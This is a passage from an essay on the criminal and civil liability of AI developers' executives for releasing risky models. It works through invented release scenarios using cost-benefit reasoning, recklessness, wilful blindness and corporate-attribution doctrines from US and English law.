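| Harm ten years away, discounted at 2% a year | $533 million | Yes |
| Harm ten years away, discounted at 7% a year | $330 million | No |
| Chance of disaster is 0.5%, not 1% | $325 million | No |

Discounting gives less weight to future harm. Its defenders point out that money not spent on safety today could be invested and buy more safety later. Critics reply that a death in ten years is just as bad for the person who dies. For harm ten years away, the answer to whether running the risk is reckless changes at a discount rate of about 2.7%.

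Ten years is a long time for an AI model, though, because developers tend to replace their models quickly. If the disaster were two years away, the prevented harm would be worth $568 million even at a 7% discount rate, and the release would still be negligent. Heavy discounting is therefore a better defence for harms that build up slowly than for an attack soon after launch.

Estimating the probability is a bigger problem. If the delay always halves the risk, it is worth its cost only when the original chance of disaster is above about 0.77%. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe precisely enough to distinguish 0.7% from 0.8%. The formula is more useful when the estimated chance is far from the break-even point, for example when a $5 million test would prevent the same harm.

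The $500 million is also questionable because it measures the company's loss from the delay. If customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, much of that money goes to the rival. An economist would count only society's loss, which could be far less.

Finally, the formula gives the same result for 50 certain deaths as for a 0.5% chance of 10,000. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate what such an average leaves out. A coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 has the same expected value as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, but few people would regard them as the same bet. They also report that most people are somewhat averse to risk in most situations. A jury might therefore judge the release more harshly than the formula implies.

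### From negligence to recklessness

On the original figures, the chief executive was negligent and knew of the risk. To convict her of recklessness under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would also have to show a gross deviation. There is no fixed ratio of benefit to cost at which a mistake becomes gross, but the delay was worth only 1.3 times its cost, and a reasonable person could have got such a close decision wrong. If the delay had cost $50 million, it would have been worth 13 times its cost, and her decision would be much easier to condemn.

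Version A might count as reckless under the English test in *R v G* but not under the American one, because the English test requires only that the person knew of the risk and unreasonably decided to take it.

American judges also disagree about what makes recklessness blameworthy. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court sentencing case, Justice Elena Kagan described it as insufficient concern with a risk, and so as less culpable than deliberately choosing a harm, according to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*. In his dissent, Kavanaugh (2021) called recklessness a "deliberate decision to endanger another", quoting an earlier case, and thought it differed from knowledge only in degree.

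An executive who studies the 1% estimate for a week before approving the release fits his description better than hers. The executive's notes would prove that she knew of the danger, but they might also show that she took it seriously. An executive who skims the estimate and forgets it leaves less evidence that she knew of the danger, but she has a worse excuse.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case if she had ignored several warnings. A Mondaq article on Florida's 2026 criminal investigation of OpenAI suggested that prosecutors may look for documented awareness, repeated warnings and design choices that the company kept despite those warnings. Three memos and a refused request for more time would be stronger evidence than one memo with a contestable estimate.

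### Do the usual justifications work?

An executive might first argue that her model will do a great deal of good. This can justify a serious risk, as it does for the surgeon, but only the benefits of releasing the model four weeks earlier count, since the rest would still arrive after the delay. Suppose an early release would save 12 lives during those weeks. At $13 million per life, that benefit is worth $156 million, enough to close the $150 million gap between the cost of the delay and the harm it prevents.

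She would need evidence for such a claim. Under the commission's guidance, jurors should consider how likely the conduct was to serve a legitimate social interest, so a possible cure for cancer counts for less than a treatment that doctors are waiting to use. It would also be inconsistent to count speculative benefits in full while dismissing a 1% risk because it is speculative.

A chief executive might instead say that she honestly disagreed with the estimate. Johnson's *Beyond Belief* (2006) argues that courts should ask how strongly a defendant held a belief, as well as whether it was reasonable. She can reasonably believe that her model is safe and still think there is a 1% chance that she is wrong, which means she is aware of a 1% risk. To deny knowing of a substantial risk, she would need to have believed that the chance was much lower, and even a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths amounts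 to an expected 10 deaths.

Disagreement helps her more when the question is whether the risk was justified. If she gave equal weight to estimates of 1% and 0.5%, the delay would be worth about $488 million, just less than its cost. A jury would want to know where the lower estimate came from. A second team's analysis would be a good reason to doubt the higher one, but a hunch she formed after seeing the rival's launch date would not.

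Not knowing the true chance of catastrophe is a poor reason to go ahead, because uncertainty can also make the delay more valuable. If she thought the chance was equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, the average would be 1.55%, and four more weeks would be worth about $1 billion.

The hardest justification to assess is an executive's claim that a rival would release a similar model anyway. If she only means that other companies take the same risks, that can be evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it, because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. The radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

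Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that one developer's irresponsible practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. Without this rule, each company could excuse a safety shortcut by pointing to its competitors, and none would ever be at fault.

The argument is more serious if releasing first makes the world safer, but an early release can do that only by displacing something worse. If the company's model and its rival's each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, releasing both brings the total chance to 1.99%.

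Skipping the four weeks could save lives overall if the rival's model is more dangerous. Suppose that model has a 3% chance of killing 10,000 people, and launching first would take enough of the rival's customers to reduce the chance to 2%. This would prevent an average of 100 deaths, while skipping the four weeks would cause an average of 50. On those figures, the release is justified. But the chief executive would need good evidence that the rival's model was more dangerous and that launching first would reduce the danger that much. She would also have to explain why she couldn't reduce it in another way, such as by warning the rival or a regulator.

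### Is it wrong to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it?

These calculations compare total harms and benefits, but they leave out who bears the risk. The surgeon's patient agrees to an operation that may save their life. Most of the people an AI model could kill have not agreed to the risk, and some may never have heard of the company.

Philosophers, including Robert Nozick in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), have long struggled to say when it is acceptable to impose a risk on someone without their consent. If people have a right not to be harmed, it is unclear how likely harm must be before imposing the risk violates that right. Banning all such risks would make driving impossible, but allowing every risk below some threshold would let a company impose an unlimited number of small ones.

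Some philosophers judge a risk by what each person could expect before anyone knew the outcome, an approach Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). If the average of 100 deaths in version A were spread evenly over 330 million people, each would have about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of dying. Someone who expected even a modest benefit from the model might reasonably accept that risk. Critics object that this approach makes it too easy to justify large numbers of deaths by spreading the risk over many people.

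Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger each other and all benefit from travel. AI development might meet it too if its benefits are widely shared. The four-week shortcut is harder to defend because most of the gain goes to the company while the extra risk falls on everyone.

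People also differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners who rank restaurants the same way, though only one will gamble on getting a table at the better restaurant. Either choice is fine when only their own dinner is at stake. But a chief executive who enjoys taking risks is not free to act on that preference when other people's lives are at stake, and the more unusual her attitude to risk is, the weaker her claim to be acting on their behalf.

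The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness doesn't mention consent. Jurors could still consider it when they decide whether the risk was justifiable, and the surgeon's case is persuasive partly because the patient agreed.

### What if nobody dies?

A homicide charge requires a death. In New Jersey, for example, to convict someone of reckless manslaughter, a jury must find that the defendant caused another person's death, according to New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Manslaughter*. Most serious offences against people also require an injury or death.

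One reason to punish risk-taking according to the harm it causes is that killing someone seems worse than endangering them. Another is that a law against every unjustified risk would give prosecutors enormous power over ordinary life. The drawback is that punishment then depends on luck. A chief executive makes the same decision whether or not anyone dies, but prosecutors could charge her with homicide only if someone does.

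Endangerment offences fill part of this gap. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Section 220.2 covers recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe through fire, explosives, poison gas, radioactive material or other means of causing widespread injury or damage. Prosecutors could argue that a dangerous AI model is one of those other means, though the Code dates from 1962 and its drafters can't have had AI models in mind.

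Reckless endangerment offences do not require a death, but the prosecutor must still prove recklessness. The penalties are also light. Colorado has set a maximum fine of $750 for reckless endangerment, compared with $500,000 for manslaughter. A $750 fine would not deter someone deciding whether to spend $500 million on a delay, although a criminal record might.

It may also matter whether anyone in particular was in danger. In *People v. Griego* (2018), the Colorado Supreme Court considered whether attempted reckless manslaughter requires a risk to an actual, discernible person. Such a requirement would be a serious obstacle in version A, where the 10,000 potential victims could be anywhere.

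### How could causation fail?

If people die, the prosecutor must connect their deaths to the decision, and the harm has to match the risk that the executive ignored. In *Johnson v. State*, an Alaska case from 2010, the prosecution argued that a man had disregarded the risk that a baby in another person's care would starve. The jury found that the baby had died of a head injury and that starvation had played no part. The trial court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. An executive could face a similar dispute if she ignored a memo about biological weapons and the deaths came from a cyberattack.

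The prosecutor would also have to choose which decision to attack. If the charge is that she skipped the last four weeks, the prosecutor can fairly easily argue that the shortcut was unjustified. But the safety lead thought the extra work would remove only half the risk, which is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt that it would have saved the victims. If the charge is that she released the model at all, the causal link is clearer, because without the release nobody could have used the model to kill them. But the jury would then have to weigh the risk against all the model's benefits, which makes the release much easier to justify.

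Other people's actions make it even harder to link the executive's decision to the harm. A criminal may have misused the model, another company may have modified it, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. The executive could also argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model a week later. Courts don't usually excuse someone for causing a death just because another person might have caused it instead. But if the criminal had used both models, the prosecutor would have to show that the executive's model made a difference.

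## Can an executive escape blame by choosing not to know?

A court can treat an executive as if she knew the truth if she was wilfully blind, meaning that she deliberately avoided confirming what she already believed. The doctrine usually doesn't reach an executive who merely never asked, and it is poorly suited to a small chance of catastrophe. In version B of the invented case, the chief executive cancelled the study that would have produced the 1% estimate. Whether she was wilfully blind depends on what she already believed, why she cancelled the study and which fact she was avoiding.

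### How avoiding the truth came to count as knowledge

In the leading American case, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he didn't know about the drugs, though there was evidence that he knew about the compartment. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

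In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also expected drug traffickers to exploit any rule that rewarded ignorance.

Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he realises there is a "high probability" that it exists, unless he sincerely believes otherwise. The trial judge had not told the jury about either the high probability requirement or the exception for honest belief. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent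 unless he realises that it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that the jury could convict Jewell even if it found that he didn't know about the drugs, although the crime required knowledge.

Appeals judges later worried that juries would use the doctrine to punish mere carelessness. In *United States v. Giovanetti*, a gambler named Nicholas Janis had rented out a house that an illegal betting ring then used to take bets by telephone. The house was just off his route to work, so he could easily have driven past to check on it, but he never did. Posner (1990) held that this was only a lack of curiosity, and the court ordered a new trial. Posner wrote that it would have been different if the house had been on Janis's usual route and he had taken a detour to avoid seeing it.

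The modern test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by its French competitor SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell the design, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no American patent markings. The court could think of no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

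The justices held, by eight votes to one, that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. They rejected a lower court's weaker test of deliberate indifference to a known risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the court had held that wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Several appeals courts have since used the test in criminal cases. Kennedy dissented again, 35 years after *Jewell*, and complained that the court had settled a question of criminal law without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

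| Test | What must the person believe? | Must the person avoid the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Jury instruction in *Jewell* | Not stated | Yes, on purpose |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.02(7) | The fact is highly probable, with no actual belief that it is false | No |
| *Global-Tech* | The fact is highly probable | Yes, through deliberate actions |

Prosecutors therefore have less to prove under the Code in one respect, because an executive who reads alarming test results and carries on may count as knowing of the problem even if she did nothing to avoid learning more. But the Code expressly protects someone who sees strong evidence of a problem and honestly concludes that the problem doesn't exist. Kennedy thought the *Global-Tech* definition could catch such a person.

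### Was the chief executive in version B wilfully blind?

Cancelling a study can be the kind of deliberate action that *Global-Tech* requires, because it stops information from reaching the chief executive. But her reason matters. If the method was flawed and she ordered a better study, she wasn't avoiding the answer. A jury could easily infer that she was avoiding it if she cancelled the study the day after poor early results arrived and wrote that she would rather not have a number on file.

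An executive who never commissions a study is closer to Janis. Posner accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, when someone suppresses normal curiosity "by an effort of will". But *Global-Tech* requires active efforts to avoid knowing, and prosecutors may struggle to prove a mental effort when nobody sent a message or cancelled a meeting. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), Posner's court reversed the drug conspiracy conviction of a bus operator who had moved money to Mexico and said he thought it came from illegal immigration.

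This distinction can favour the less careful company. A developer that plans 20 safety studies and cancels one leaves evidence of avoidance. A rival that plans none leaves no such evidence, so a prosecutor probably couldn't prove wilful blindness, though the rival could still be liable for negligence.

Pentalpha's conduct suggests that an executive can also avoid the truth by commissioning a review and withholding the information the reviewer most needs. Suppose a developer's own staff have found a way around a model's safeguards. The chief executive hires outside testers, doesn't tell them about it, gives them three days and then relies on their clean report. Although she ordered testing, she looks more like Sham than an executive who orders none does.

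Even with clear evidence of avoidance, a prosecutor would have trouble proving the "high probability" element. In version B, the study would have put the chance of the model killing 10,000 people at 1%, and nobody thinks those deaths are likely. The deaths are also a future result, not an existing fact, and the Model Penal Code says a person acts knowingly with respect to a result only if they are practically certain it will happen.

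The prosecutor could instead describe the fact as the model's 1% risk of causing mass death. The chief executive could then be highly confident of that fact even though the deaths remain unlikely. If she thought the model was 70% likely to carry that risk and 30% likely to carry none, her overall estimate of the chance of mass death would be 0.7%, or 70 deaths on average.

But that belief already makes her aware of a risk, which is what recklessness requires. The prosecutor would usually do better to charge her with recklessness based on what she did know, since also proving that she avoided confirming it would add little. Cancelling the study deprived the prosecution of its best document, but she was still aware of the danger.

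Wilful blindness fits better when the offence requires knowledge of something that is already true. For example, the executive might tell a regulator that her company knows of no way around the model's safeguards, after two employees have told her that they have probably found one and she has stopped them from checking. If a way around the safeguards did exist, a court could treat her as knowing that her statement was false.

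The cancellation can also be negligent in its own right, even if the release is not. On a 0.7% risk, the four-week delay would prevent an average of 35 deaths, worth $455 million at $13 million each. It would cost $500 million, so on what she knew, releasing the model passes the Learned Hand test. With the study, though, she could have delayed only if the danger was real. There was a 70% chance of that, and the delay would then have been worth $150 million more than it cost:

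70% × ($650 million − $500 million) = $105 million

A conclusive study that cost $5 million and caused no delay itself would have been well worth the money. The executive's careless decision was to cancel the study, and a claimant who examined only the release might miss that.

### Is choosing not to know as bad as knowing?

Browning's main reason for punishing Jewell was that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. If he was right, the chief executives in versions A and B deserve the same blame. Philosophers have found this much less obvious than the courts have.

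In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy compared a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury with one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying. He thought culpability might depend on a person's reason for staying ignorant, and cited Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009). An AI executive might also have a good reason to cancel a test of whether a model can design a new pathogen, because a successful result would itself be dangerous to possess. She should then act as if the danger is real, since cancelling the test gives her no new reason to think the model is safe.

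David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox has already decided to do wrong and stays ignorant to prepare a defence. An ostrich hides from the truth because facing it would be painful, and might behave well if forced to look. The fox seems to deserve no less blame than someone who acts with full knowledge, since he lacks only the proof he took care to avoid. The ostrich has a better claim to leniency.

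To decide whether the chief executive in version B is a fox or an ostrich, a jury would have to ask whether she would have released the model if she had seen the 1% estimate. An earlier release despite a similar warning would suggest that she is a fox, while a history of acting on bad results would suggest an ostrich. Cancelling the study may have done more harm if she is an ostrich, even though an ostrich has the better character. An ostrich would have delayed the release after seeing the estimate, which might have saved the victims, whereas a fox would have released the model anyway, so the cancellation made no difference to them.

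Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994) that punishing chosen ignorance under a statute that requires knowledge conflicts with the principle of legality. Under that principle, courts may punish only what the law already prohibits, and a person who lacks the required knowledge hasn't committed the crime, however blameworthy she is. On this view, a legislature that wants to punish chosen ignorance should say so in the statute.

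Alexander Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) partly defends the doctrine. Sarch accepts that wilful ignorance is not always as bad as knowledge and emphasises how seriously the person breached a duty to find out. This approach suits safety decisions better than a search for the executive's secret motives. A chief executive controls the budget and the testing schedule, and the people at risk cannot run the study, so she has a strong duty to inquire.

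Chosen ignorance can even be worse than knowledge in one respect, because the chief executive keeps everyone else ignorant too. A director, a regulator or the next chief executive can find the estimate in version A and act on it, but in version B there is no estimate to find.

### How people behave when they can look away

Experiments suggest that many people avoid inconvenient information even when it is free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When they could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they could see only their own payment. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out which. About 44% didn't click. When the $6 option did leave the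 stranger only $1, the share choosing the equal split was roughly half what it had been with full information.

A later review, *Ignorance by choice* by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, found the same pattern across 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. Forty per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could choose whether to see the information than when they received it automatically.

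These figures give a rough guess of how many people resemble Luban's ostrich. If the whole fall in altruism came from the 40% who looked away, about 39% of them (15.6 divided by 40) would have behaved better had they been informed. The rest would have made the same choice anyway, though some were probably inattentive rather than building a defence. The guess pools experiments with different designs, so it only suggests that both types are common.

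In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2014), Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber tested whether ignorance protects people from punishment. A third participant saw the decision and its result and could then pay to punish the decision-maker. People who stayed ignorant and caused an unfair outcome received less punishment than people who knowingly caused the same outcome. But the third participants also punished the choice to stay ignorant when no unfair outcome followed.

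That result is evidence that ordinary people don't judge as the equal-blame argument describes, though they could be mistaken about what is fair. It also supports taking action over a cancelled study even in the 99 releases out of 100 where nobody dies. The experiments all involved small sums and strangers. An executive has far more at stake, has lawyers to advise her, and works with colleagues who may object, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often chief executives choose not to know.

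### How developers can control what there is to know

An executive can limit what people learn about a danger without cancelling a study. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways a firm can interfere with evidence of risk. It can influence what research takes place, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. They argue that AI developers may have incentives to do all four, which is a reason to look for misconduct but not evidence that it happened.

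*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes a similar inference. It finds that corporate laboratories focus more on theoretical risks than on documented harms from products already in use, and it suggests that commercial incentives may discourage research that could hurt sales or attract regulation. The gap could also have innocent causes, such as researchers finding other problems more interesting or important.

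There is some evidence that AI companies have tried to shape public policy. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) reported that researchers had found examples of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve an industry's interests. Lobbying a government is different from misleading it about the results of a safety test, however. The public evidence about developers fits the four practices only loosely:

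| Practice | Closest public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing research | Sources told journalists that OpenAI managers refused a safety team's requests for compute | Whether anyone wanted to prevent a finding |
| Controlling who sees results | Amodei conceded that Anthropic chooses what its risk reports omit | Whether it has omitted anything important |
| Shaping trust in evidence | Holyrood reported examples of corporate capture | Whether any company distorted evidence of catastrophic risk |
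| Not acknowledging risks | Saeri and colleagues found that two of 13 large general-purpose developers acknowledged misalignment | Whether the silent companies were managing it privately |

None of this shows that an executive at a frontier developer cancelled a study to avoid its result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that litigation eventually exposed tobacco companies' internal research, but only after devastating damage to public health. It notes that frontier developers likewise hold the most complete information about their own models.

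### Can a company be punished for studying a risk?

Executives also have a legitimate reason to fear safety studies, because juries sometimes punish companies for conducting them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. According to *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), the award was so large partly because the company had explicitly compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

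Viscusi tested this reaction on almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident case, and the cases varied in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost. Even a sound analysis of the kind government agencies use did not reduce punitive damages.

A company that placed a higher value on human life faced a larger penalty. The likely reason is anchoring, in which people unconsciously shift their answers towards a number they have just seen. An executive who values each life at $13 million should be more willing to pay for safety than one who uses $5 million, but she also gives the jury a higher number to start from.

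Robert MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the finding should surprise nobody after the Pinto affair, in which Ford's decision against an $11 safety change caused outrage. Jurors may accept analysis as such but think that a company showed contempt for its customers if it put a dollar value on their lives and then chose the cheaper option. That is a reasonable moral view, but it gives companies an incentive to choose the cheaper option without doing the calculation.

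The incentive could be large. Suppose a chief executive intends to release a model whatever the study finds, and expects a written estimate to add $10 billion to the damages if a disaster follows. At a 1% chance of disaster, the estimate would cost her company $100 million on average, or 20 times the price of the $5 million study. If she would act on a bad result, she has less reason to avoid the study, because it might prevent the disaster. The penalty for analysis therefore most discourages the executives who are least willing to change course.

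Later experiments suggest that courts would find this problem hard to fix. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that awards depended on how lawyers presented a company's analysis, but that mock jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Jurors also made particularly large errors when a loss was unlikely but large, as in an AI catastrophe. Viscusi reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges did better. Mock jurors had less at stake than real ones and nobody to compensate, so these experiments are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is in real trials.

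### Making it safer to look

Ezell and Bucknall set out seven kinds of policy response to harmful information practices: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity, outside risk assessment, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges, and compulsory experiments. Some of these conflict. For example, limits on confidentiality would help victims obtain a company's analysis, but a wider privilege could keep it out of court.

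Requiring the study by law before release would solve much of the problem in version B. Cancelling it would then be a violation whatever the chief executive believed, and a regulator could act before anyone was hurt. The requirement would also cover the rival that never planned a study, and having nothing on file would be less of an advantage because a missing report would itself be evidence of a breach.

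It is hard to decide what counts as a test. A company could satisfy a vague duty with an easy evaluation, but a detailed list of tests could be out of date within months. A regulator might do better to set the question the company must answer, such as whether an ordinary user can get round a model's safeguards, and let outside experts judge whether the company's method was good enough.

Protecting good-faith analysis would address Viscusi's problem more directly. American evidence law already has a similar rule for repairs. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, partly so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. The rule doesn't protect a risk estimate written before a release.

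A complete privilege for such estimates would go too far. In version A, the estimate is the best proof that the chief executive knew of the danger, and hiding it would protect the decision that recklessness law is meant to punish. A narrower rule could let jurors see the analysis when they decide what she knew, but stop them from adding punitive damages just because the company had put a price on safety. Legislatures could also limit the protection to companies that gave the analysis to a regulator before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that publishing safety information and having outsiders verify it could also protect developers in later lawsuits.

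Outside reviewers can also reveal missing studies. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a reviewer who lacks the information to judge whether a company kept a safety commitment could say so in the final report. A board that read that report would find it harder to claim later that nobody had noticed the information was missing.

Reviewers still depend on what employees tell them. Staff may withhold or alter information because they fear retaliation or legal consequences, or because the company has a "code of silence". If a chief executive has made clear that she dislikes bad news, her staff may stop proposing studies that might produce it, so she may never need to cancel one.

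## How can a company be at fault when no one person is?

A company can be at fault without any one guilty person if a court adds together what its employees knew, or judges how it organised its work. Most criminal rules instead attribute an individual's crime to the company, so a prosecutor has to find that individual first. In version C of the invented case, there may be no such individual, because three teams each held one worrying finding about the model and nobody combined them before the chief executive approved the release.

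### When an employee's crime counts as the company's

American federal courts apply respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". If an employee of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty of it too. The Supreme Court approved this rule for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after railway managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper.

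A company's precautions are generally no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association. The threat violated company policy and his manager's instructions, but a federal appeals court still upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction. Precautions matter more when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and when judges sentence it.

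In version C, respondeat superior helps a prosecutor only if one employee committed the whole crime. If a team leader had seen all three findings, understood the danger and cleared the model anyway, that leader's recklessness could make the company guilty even though the chief executive knew nothing. But if three people each took a tolerable risk, no employee committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company.

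A homicide charge would usually come under state law, which can be narrower than federal law. Section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code, which a number of states have adapted, generally allows a company to be convicted only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

### From the directing mind to the senior manager

Under the identification doctrine, English courts traditionally found that a company had a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" had one. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco store advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs left. According to Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), the House of Lords held that the store manager's actions were not Tesco's because he did not represent its directing mind.

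Even a chief executive might not count as a company's directing mind. In 2018 a court considered fraud charges against Barclays over its arrangements with Qatari investors. It found that the chief executive and finance director were not the bank's directing mind for that deal, because they lacked full authority to agree it on their own. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, objected in 2022 that the doctrine was easier to use against small companies. It also gave directors a reason to keep the company's structure complex and its board uninvolved, since both made a conviction less likely.

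Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From 26 December 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act has extended this to every criminal offence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The official notes mention strategic compliance roles, so a frontier developer's head of safety would probably qualify.

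The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, but the company need not have benefited from the act or known about it. Having good procedures in place is not a defence. According to Mondaq, the older doctrine still applies as an alternative.

The new rule doesn't apply when all the relevant conduct happens abroad, unless the company would have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. A developer whose executives made every decision in San Francisco might escape it. It is also unclear where a manager's authority ends. One question raised in written evidence to Parliament was whether a company could be guilty if a manager drove dangerously between meetings. By July 2026 prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability And Senior Manager Attribution*.

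In version A, Section 250 would let a prosecutor attribute the chief executive's recklessness to the company without needing an argument like the one in Barclays. It would help much less in version C, because a senior manager still has to commit the offence, and three managers who each hold a third of the evidence can't be treated together as one offender.

Strict liability offences are an exception. An English company can be guilty of these through an ordinary employee, even if nobody was at fault, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*. If Parliament made it a strict liability offence to release a model without a combined assessment of its dangers, the company in version C would be guilty regardless of what anyone knew.

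### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court came close to solving the problem of version C. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

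The appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that large companies divide their work and information into small pieces and shouldn't be able to avoid liability by saying that no one person knew all of it. This doctrine of collective knowledge would treat the company in version C as knowing all three findings.

Besides knowledge, the crime required the bank to have broken the law wilfully. The court found wilfulness from evidence that some employees knew about the duty to report and that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to it, rather than by adding innocent states of mind together.

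Later courts have mostly been reluctant to establish a company's intent by combining the mental states of different employees. In *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's* (1988), a New York federal court required at least one person to have the guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), an appeals court rejected an instruction that let jurors combine different employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) cites cases against DuPont and Ford as examples of a more permissive approach, "collective scienter", which treats the combined acts or mental states of many employees as the company's own.

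It makes sense to treat knowledge and intent differently. A company can store facts in different places and bring them together when it needs them, but intent involves a decision, and you can't make a decision by adding up facts that nobody has compared. Recklessness is harder to place because it requires both awareness of a risk and a choice to run it. In version C, collective knowledge might establish the awareness, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the choice, and the chief executive didn't choose to run a risk she had never heard of.

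### Finding fault in the organisation

Britain's corporate manslaughter offence grew out of cases with the same problem. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. Captains had asked for warning lights, but managers had dismissed the idea. An official inquiry found fault at every level of the company. But in 1990 the judge stopped the manslaughter trial of the operator, P&O European Ferries, because prosecutors couldn't prove the case against any one person senior enough to count as the company's directing mind.

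Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, prosecutors no longer need to identify one guilty individual. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the company's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management's role must be a substantial element of the breach, so small companies are still easier to prosecute. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, was a small firm fined £385,000 in 2011 over the death of an employee in a trench collapse.

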